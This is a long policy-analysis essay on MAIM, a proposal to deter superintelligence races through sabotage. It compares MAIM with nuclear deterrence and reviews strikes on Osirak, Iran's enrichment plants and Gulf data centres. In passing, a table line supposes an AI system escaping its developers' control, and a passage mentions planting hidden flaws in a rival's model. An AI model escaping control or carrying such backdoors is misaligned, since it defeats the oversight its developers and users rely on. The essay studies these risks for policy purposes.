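Under MAIM, rivals would begin with spying, then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Beyond those come wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds killing researchers and, as the most extreme step, using nuclear weapons. He thinks China would be much less likely to take the more extreme steps than the milder ones.

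Starting with the mildest measures gives the target a chance to back down, shows it how seriously the attacker takes the matter, and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. But a covert attack can't do all of this at once. If the target believes its machines failed by accident, it learns nothing about the attacker's intentions. If it realises what happened, it will repair the weakness and perhaps retaliate.

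Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to take several steps that would make the arrangement less dangerous:

- Discuss in advance which AI projects each side would find intolerable, and tie the threat of sabotage to those.
- Build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.
- Learn to tell a project that threatens the balance of power from a data centre that only serves customers.
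- Avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a race.
- Let rivals verify what the data centres are doing, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone.

The request to leave AI projects exposed to sabotage has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences partly so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Delaney likewise lists not pursuing "cybersecurity level 5", which is meant to keep out the most capable states, among the policies that would support MAIM.

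But weak security lets in thieves as well as saboteurs. A spy who can confirm that a laboratory isn't automating its research can probably also copy its best model, and criminals could exploit some of the same security weaknesses. The AI Futures Project wanted a domestic pause partly to give American laboratories time to secure their models against China. A government would struggle to follow that advice while leaving the same laboratories open to Chinese sabotage.

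### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, a rival can have nuclear weapons but faces retaliation for using them. Each side protects enough missiles to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first. MAIM would instead stop a rival from getting superintelligence in the first place.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI meets none of them reliably.

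| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves gradually, with no obvious moment to respond |
| The victim can see missiles coming | A country might conceal its AI project, or rivals might misjudge how dangerous it is |
| The victim knows who attacked | An attacker can imitate another country's methods |
| Enough weapons survive to hit back | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-assisted attack |
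| Retaliation is almost sure to devastate the attacker | The attack may fail, or the project may move elsewhere |
| Warheads don't launch themselves | An AI system might escape its developers' control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Neither government yet operates by these rules |

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in a March RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

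Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than with the Cold War. If the aim is to disrupt a project before it succeeds, a state doesn't have to survive a first strike or work out who attacked it. Fear of sabotage can discourage a government even if it never learns who the saboteur was.

This answers the table's points about retaliation fairly well, but it leaves a more serious difference unaddressed. Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, points out in a later essay that MAIM reverses the Cold War incentive to wait (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). During the Cold War, a government whose missiles would survive an attack could wait when its radar showed something odd, because it could still retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government that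 suspects a rival is about to finish superintelligence may think it has to act before the evidence is clear.

Knowing who attacked also affects how the victim responds, even if it doesn't matter for deterrence. No government ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have thought the US government was responsible and responded in kind.

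### Is a small lead a threat to survival?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. If progress stayed steady, or China could steal the leading models, no large gap would open. Nuclear powers could also protect their weapons well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation, whatever AI the other side had. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead, because governments can disconnect the warheads' control systems from outside networks.

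A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending the original paper, accepts that a small gap would give rivals little reason to attack. But the same lead in time could become a much larger lead in capability. If automated research went ten times as fast as research does now, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of progress at the present rate. A cautious general wouldn't want to risk falling that far behind, even though it is unclear whether such a lead would be enough to overcome a nuclear arsenal.

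Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive more slowly, through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Factories and laboratories would need years to turn its ideas into weapons or products, so he doesn't expect a single moment when one country could impose its will on everyone. He thinks AI-assisted terrorism and accidents are more likely dangers, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent either.

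MAIM depends less on which of them is right than on what leaders believe. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts don't expect a sudden strategic defeat and care as much about spreading AI through the economy as about having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. But a Chinese analyst who wanted to persuade superiors of MAIM's first premise could quote what Trump has said about winning superintelligence.

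### Would anyone see it coming?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can't observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a new algorithm can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or be spread over too many laboratories for them to watch.

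Arnold thinks spying on a laboratory could itself start a conflict, since an agent who can monitor the laboratory can also steal from it. A government might also confuse its rivals by making its programme look less advanced than it is.

Both kinds of mistake would be dangerous. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistook this for an attempt to build superintelligence, it might attack needlessly. If it missed a real attempt, China might soon be too powerful to oppose.

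False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence this year, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90% of real cases but also in 10% of harmless ones. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. If every alarm led to an attack, about two attacks in three would hit a rival that was not making a bid. A government that waited for better evidence would make fewer such mistakes, but it would give a rival more time to complete a real bid.

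Arnold expects each side to know this and to fear that the other will strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also think an intelligence recursion would take months or years, which would leave time to notice it. Inspections would reduce the guesswork further.

Governments would spy on each other's AI and worry about it even without a policy of sabotage. But a government that has announced such a policy will have attack plans ready and its reputation at stake, so a false alarm could do more harm. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the nuclear comparison.

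### Where to draw the red line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines the proposal with a checklist taken from research on deterrence. A threat should work if

1. nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line,
2. the other side can detect a crossing,
3. everyone understands where the line is,
4. the side making the threat is able to carry it out,
5. it is also willing to,
6. the damage would outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and
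7. the target cares about costs and benefits at all.

MIRI considers the red line to be MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks has given "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of what should provoke sabotage. By then the dangerous system might be very close, leaving little time for a late warning or a slow decision. A company could also approach the line in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training run.

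The small steps have already begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The August figure is well short of full automation, but it isn't obvious which later figure should alarm Beijing. At 60%, Anthropic could say that people still ran the important parts, and by 95% it would probably be too late for China to act. Chinese officials would also be relying on a number that an American company had calculated for itself.

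Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without defining exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". If talks failed to make the limits clear, the first mild acts of sabotage would do so.

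Vague threats probably work well against sudden, dramatic acts, since anyone who blacks out a country knows that this will provoke it. But automating research is gradual and profitable, and every AI company has reasons to do a little more each month. To be safe, a government would have to restrain its companies well before they reached the point that would trigger sabotage, and if the threat were vague, it couldn't tell them when to stop.

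MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres large enough for frontier AI. Rivals can see both of these, and a mistake at that stage would still leave time to respond. The drawback is that the world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep ordinary AI development going. With a line that early, MAIM looks much like MIRI's draft treaty with its Protective Actions.

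### Would sabotage work, and would it last?

Even a good red line is useless if rivals can't stop a project that crosses it. MIRI doubts that they can, noting that the Stuxnet attack on Natanz probably affected only about a ninth of the centrifuges. Developers can also restore a model from saved copies, and operators who notice an attack on their chips can stop it from spreading by turning off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild damaged data centres or move its training elsewhere.

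In war games that MIRI's author has watched, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but spying, hacking and even bombing did not stop either one. The author admits that this is a small sample. The games' rules also relied on guesses about how well sabotage works.

A government that recovers from sabotage can try again. If each attempt at superintelligence had a 90% chance of being stopped, a government that made five attempts would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^5). MAIM therefore has to keep working for as long as anyone wants to race.

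Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that a decisive attack is impossible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest projects depend on a few huge buildings and a fragile supply chain. They say a country could protect these, but would fall behind because of the time and money it took. Delaney suggests that an attacker might also plant hidden flaws in a rival's model, or just claim to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces.

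These positions are partly compatible. Disabling a few of the biggest sites might delay a leading project by months, which could matter a great deal if its rivals were close behind. But it wouldn't end the programme, and a government determined to race would start moving its computing somewhere safer.

Protecting AI projects well against everything except missiles can also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and committing an open act of war.

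### What the racer stands to lose

Rehman and colleagues also question whether sabotage would deter anyone even if it worked. A government that continues its AI project until a rival destroys it ends up in much the same position as if it had given the project up, except that it had a chance of winning.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let G be the value of winning the race, K the cost of the project, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. A government that races gets G with probability 1 − s and pays K either way, so racing pays unless

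s > 1 − K/G.

If the prize is worth 50 times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 98% of the time to make racing a bad bet. Now suppose that the attack also does further damage, P. The condition becomes

s > (G − K)/(G + P).

If the threatened damage P is as large as the prize, a 49% chance of success is enough to deter the rival. But damage on that scale would have to come from attacks on much more than AI. MIRI also concludes that a threat only to spoil the project is fairly safe to make but probably too weak, and that a stronger threat risks a general war.

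Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. That government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals aimed their threats at the riskiest ones. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardly any government would race regardless of the consequences once it expected rivals to carry out their threats.

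The first answer is persuasive but lowers the goal from preventing superintelligence to delaying it. The second depends on how leaders weigh the danger. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would value winning less, so a weaker threat would be enough to deter it. MIRI adds that leaders often dislike a gamble even when the odds favour it, and that a high chance of wasting a huge investment might deter them.

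A country threatened with sabotage can also deter it by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and not sabotage American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja used much the same American warning to argue that vague threats deter. If they are right, the warning should also discourage China from sabotaging American AI.

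Another difficulty, according to Mazarr, is that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. That gives a racing government a reason to hurry and its rivals a reason to strike early.

Delaney has roughly estimated the odds of each step in the chain, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that also happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

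These are one researcher's judgements, and his second step counts only delays caused by actual attacks. A fully effective threat would never have to be carried out, so the 25% could understate how often fear alone might slow the race. It could also overstate MAIM's value as an alternative to a moratorium, since a six-month delay is much shorter than a lasting ban.

### When the computing spreads out

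All four premises are easiest to believe if a bid for superintelligence takes place in a few enormous buildings. The largest training runs still do, but automated research doesn't have to, because most copies of a model can work separately. Suppose eight H100s run one copy of a model, and each copy does the work of 20 research agents. Five thousand agents would then need only 2,000 chips, drawing about 3 megawatts, and a company could divide the chips among several ordinary data centres.

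The agents would still need computers for their experiments, which could take far more computing than the agents themselves. So a rival could probably see that a company had a lot of chips, but it would struggle to see whether people or AI systems were deciding how to use them. Hendrycks's example of a red line depends on this distinction, which would be much easier for an inspector inside the company to make than for someone studying satellite images.

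Many of the chips also have other users. The same data centre may serve millions of customers by day and run experiments at night, so sabotaging the research would disrupt the service for those customers too. And to stop a Chinese project that ran on rented chips, the American government might have to sabotage data centres in Malaysia or another country that was not involved in the dispute.

Wildeford and Delaney observed that governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Attackers have since struck commercial data centres in the Gulf, so that taboo is now weaker. But those strikes weren't between two nuclear powers, which is the case that matters for MAIM.

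Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure. He also wants the two rival countries to promise not to attack each other's AI. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in their AGI Rideout strategy. These protections might make an attack less tempting, because the attack would probably fail. Hiding chips would also make a moratorium harder to enforce, because inspectors would have trouble finding them too.

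### Could threats lead to a verified agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a step towards a treaty. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage would help enforce the halt. It would also give governments a reason to admit inspectors, because a country that could prove its data centre was only serving customers would have less reason to fear an attack. Over time, inspections and agreed limits could replace spying and secret sabotage.

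Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar sequence in the Cold War. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. They nearly went to war over Cuba before the instability of their competition led them to negotiate limits on missiles and defences.

MIRI argues that the AI version of deterrence is circular. Governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. They could instead threaten something else the rival values, such as its civilian infrastructure, until it let inspectors in. That would be blackmail, and a nuclear power would have strong reason to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead start with what spies can already see and negotiate from there.

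Sabotage can also make inspections harder to get, as Iran's removal of the IAEA's cameras from Karaj suggests. A Chinese laboratory that had just suffered an unexplained failure would probably be equally reluctant to show an American inspector how its machines worked.

MAIM might make inspection easier in one way. Coe and Vaynman pointed out that inspectors might learn enough to plan an attack. Two governments that had both accepted MAIM would have less to lose from this, because they would already have agreed to stay vulnerable. But both would have to accept it sincerely, since a government that still hoped to race would treat every inspection as preparation for sabotage.

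Delaney therefore thinks a MAIM arrangement needs verification to survive. Without it, each side would feel pressure to secretly try to build superintelligence before the other did. He recommends verification research both to people who favour MAIM and to people who would prefer that the United States race, since either group might later want an agreement. Mazarr would start with promises of restraint and cooperation on dangers that both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The US–China dialogue has so far been closer to Mazarr's approach, as neither government has made it conditional on a threat to the other's data centres.

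An agreement that grew out of MAIM might also allow more AI development than a moratorium would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave room for a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several countries, so their aim is to stop any one country from racing ahead. The supervising countries would still need to agree on a maximum pace and check that nobody was running a faster project elsewhere.

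## What have military strikes achieved against nuclear sites and data centres?

The most forceful steps on MAIM's escalation ladder involve missiles and bombs. As far as anyone knows, no government has bombed a data centre to slow a rival's AI. But armed forces have attacked nuclear plants to slow bomb programmes since the Second World War, and in March 2026 Iranian drones knocked out commercial data centres in the Gulf. It helps to judge these attacks separately on what they destroyed, how much time the target lost, and how well outsiders could follow the target's programme afterwards. A strike can destroy a building without delaying the programme much, or delay it by several years but leave outsiders unable to tell what the target is doing in the meantime.

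### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that hadn't started operating. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States in 1991, and many politicians credited Israel. Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, thanked the pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years.

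Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), doubts that it caused much delay at all. Iraq wanted plutonium from the reactor, but Osirak's design was poor for making it. Even the most compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms, and Iraq might not have been able to build one that small. Estimates of the reactor's yearly output varied a lot:

| Source of estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
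|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |

These figures assume that nobody interfered. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

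After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants and hide the heat that could reveal them.

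Much of this story comes from the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, who contradict one another. Saddam's son-in-law called one of them, Khidhir Hamza, a "professional liar". The exact figures may therefore be unreliable, but the secret programme's existence isn't in doubt, because inspectors found it after the 1991 war.

Jeremy Tamsett makes what Reiter considers the best case for the raid, arguing that the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and planned to build a thousand, and David Albright estimated that it would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Its scientists also hadn't solved several problems in designing the weapon. Reiter therefore thinks Iraq wouldn't have had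 a bomb by 1991 with or without the raid.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. She agrees with Tamsett that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. But she finds that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid triggered one. Ten years after the raid, despite a lot of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, however, dates Saddam's order for a bomb to December 1979, before the raid.

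Braut-Hegghammer's verdict seems the most plausible, because it explains both why Iraq took so long and why it tried so much harder after 1981. The programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. American bombers missed some nuclear sites in that war, partly because the United States didn't know they existed. Inspectors found and dismantled those sites afterwards, using powers that only a defeated country would have accepted.

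### Other attacks, and some that never happened

Israel's attack on Osirak is the most famous of more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set production back by a few months. Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, months before Israel did, and caused only minor damage.

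The clearest success may be Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007. North Korea was helping to build the reactor, which wasn't yet running. Syria bulldozed the remains and isn't known to have built a replacement. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult anyway.

Iraq and Syria each had one main nuclear facility when Israel attacked, and both relied on foreigners to build it. By contrast, Fuhrmann, writing before the recent wars, listed six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably need to destroy. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), he and Sarah Kreps studied strikes on nuclear programmes as a group and concluded that strikes can delay a programme only under fairly favourable conditions.

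Governments have also considered many attacks they didn't carry out. The United States thought about bombing China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s, even with tactical nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union considered bombing them in 1969. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. Governments probably hold back most often when a strike looks likely to fail or its drawbacks look too great, so the attacks that did happen may make bombing look more effective than it would be against a typical target.

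In the International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country at an early stage may decide that starting again would cost too much. One that is partway there may rebuild or give up. One that can already run every part of the programme itself knows how to replace what it lost, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. In 2011 she put Iran in this last group and warned that an attack might speed up its path to a bomb.

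### Iran's enrichment plants

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs designed to reach buried targets. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that Iran had just declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Early estimates of the delay ranged from a few months, in a leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to the one to two years that the Pentagon gave in July 2025. The longer estimate has held up better so far. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in November 2025 that Iran wasn't enriching uranium because of the damage to its plants. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild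 any of the damaged facilities, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026).

By then the United States and Israel had fought a second war with Iran. It began on 28 February 2026 and its main phase lasted 40 days. The two sides signed a memorandum in June to end it, but were exchanging fire again in July.

Press accounts differ on whether the second war did much damage to Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters and JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* mention only the June 2025 strikes when they describe the damage. Hürriyet Daily News reports that nuclear facilities were also attacked in 2026, and Grossi spoke of damage from "the military attacks of 2025 and 2026". The accounts are compatible if the 2025 strikes had already disabled the enrichment plants and the 2026 strikes mostly added to the damage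 or hit other sites.

Darkhovin, where Iran was building a nuclear power station, may have been one such site. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in July that the United States had struck it, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A half-built power station would have played no part in enriching uranium, so this strike would hardly have changed how soon Iran could make a bomb.

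The second war suggests that the first strikes were not a lasting solution. Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, told Congress in written testimony that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran hadn't tried to rebuild it. President Trump nevertheless said that he had to go to war to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave other reasons too, including Iran's growing stock of missiles and drones. But eight months after the first strikes, Washington clearly wasn't persuaded that destroying the plants had ended the danger.

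### What inspectors can no longer see

Before June 2025 the IAEA knew that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and was supposed to check it every month. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that on 27 February 2026, the day before the second war, the agency said it couldn't give the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but outside observers couldn't tell what the vehicles were doing.

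The bombed plants matter less if that uranium survived, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. By the standard formula, it takes about 4,800 separative work units, the usual measure of enrichment work, to turn natural uranium into enough 90% material for one bomb, but only 50 or 60 if the uranium is already at 60%. A single cascade of 164 IR-1s, the old centrifuges that Stuxnet attacked, could do this last stage in about five months, and the same number of Iran's newer IR-6s could do it in about a month. A hidden plant for this stage could therefore be tiny compared with Natanz, though Iran would still have to build the weapon itself.

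Iran may already have another site for enrichment, at Isfahan. The IAEA has never inspected the enrichment plant there and doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds any nuclear material, JNS reports, citing the Associated Press. The statement about rebuilding by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, covers only the damaged facilities. Inspectors in the 1980s could have truthfully said much the same about Iraq, which pursued enrichment in secret elsewhere instead of rebuilding Osirak.

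Access has shrunk with each war. Between June 2025 and February 2026, inspectors visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except for a power station under construction. In 2026 the only visit reported since the second war began was to the Bushehr nuclear power station in September. (JNS calls this the only visit since June 2025, which contradicts the agency's own report in February.)

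That same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran has answered that inspections can't resume while Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added that the agency had no right to demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*). He also said that Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack.

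Iran's stated reason for keeping inspectors out is hard to dismiss, because an air force could use an inspector's report on the uranium's location to choose targets. Iran also has other motives, since uncertainty about the uranium gives it something to bargain with.

Intelligence agencies can fill some of the gap. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, so it evidently knew a lot about the programme. But spies look for signs of particular activities, and showing that no material is missing requires inspectors to account for every kilogram. The strikes have delayed Iran by well over a year, and possibly much longer. Nobody outside Iran can say how quickly it could now build a bomb if it decided to, because that depends on material and equipment that inspectors have been unable to check.

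### Iran's drones and Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the research group Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

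The drones damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and started fires, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability* pointed out that the fences and guards that keep intruders out of data centres do not stop attacks from the air.

AWS had not planned for these failures. It divides each region into availability zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. In the UAE, two of the three zones failed at once. Several large banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, which took the whole region offline.

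The Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it did work for the US military. AWS declined to comment. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) cites reports that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran. The Guards also published a list of 29 technology targets across the region.

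Six months later the sites were still largely out of service. AWS announced on 15 September that it couldn't recover anything stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) also described the data centres as still offline. Continued fighting may explain part of the delay, since it is difficult to repair buildings that could be hit again.

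In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported the claim but could not confirm it. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack, and AWS's public dashboards showed no change in service, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). The dashboards don't prove much either way, because the region had been offline since April.

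The strikes did much less harm to AWS's customers than to its buildings. Most customers had moved before the losses became permanent, and AWS said they had restarted in other regions "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Those who permanently lost data had kept no copy elsewhere.

### From centrifuges to AI chips

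The Gulf attacks show that a few drones can put a data centre out of action for at least six months. A frontier training site would be a more tempting target. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. The attacker wouldn't have to hit the chips, because they can't run without power and cooling. But if the chips survived, the owner could move them elsewhere or repair the site sooner.

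The model itself would be much harder to destroy, because an attacker would have to find every saved copy. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second could send it to another country in under half an hour.

Strikes on data centres therefore gain time mainly by reducing the number of chips. Suppose a country has 500,000 H100-equivalents split equally among five sites and is training a large frontier model at one of them. If a rival destroys that site, the developer can load the last saved copy of the model at another, using chips that had been serving paying customers, and might lose a few days. If the rival destroys four of the five sites, the country has 100,000 chips left. A training run that could have taken 12 days on all 500,000 now takes 58, a delay of less than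 seven weeks.

The damage would add up over time, because researchers would also have only a fifth of the computing for their experiments. The time gained also depends on how quickly the country could replace its chips. A country that could order more from TSMC would mostly be waiting for new buildings. If the main suppliers refused to sell, it would need its own chip factories, and the delay could last years. So a strike would work much better alongside export controls, and a strike on a chip factory might matter more than one on a data centre.

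Survivors would also learn from the attack. The UAE is already considering splitting up a major AI project and putting parts of it underground, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Iraq did the same with its nuclear plants after Osirak. The KGB's lessons in hiding heat would be just as useful to the owner of a secret data centre.

A strike could also make the chip count on which a moratorium depends unreliable. If inspectors had registered 100,000 chips at a site, they couldn't be sure afterwards how many had burned and how many the owner had removed beforehand, and they might not be allowed near the site to check. Ten thousand H100s in standard eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes, so perhaps ten lorries could carry them away. A government planning a strike under MIRI's draft treaty would have to weigh the chips it expected to destroy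 against those that inspectors would lose track of.

If Braut-Hegghammer's pattern holds for AI, strikes would achieve least against the United States and China, which have the researchers, money and many separate sites, and could rebuild with more determination than before. Strikes would cause the longest delay in a small state that had imported all its chips and put them in one or two buildings. Suppliers could also hold back this kind of state most easily without bombing it.

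## Which of these measures is most likely to lead to war?

A strike on a rival's data centres would probably gain the attacker months rather than years, and the rival might retaliate. Governments have nevertheless started wars because they expected to be weaker later. Milder measures such as sanctions or sabotage could also lead to war if they convince the target that its position is about to get worse.

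### The promise a rising country can't make

War is wasteful, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and gains by exaggerating them. Another is the commitment problem, in which a settlement would suit both sides today but one of them will have reason to break it later.

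Suppose two equally strong countries divide 100 units of benefits a year for three years. If they go to war, each loses 10 units and the winner gets all the benefits from then on. A country that fights at the start can expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 units, so both would do better to share equally and get 150 each.

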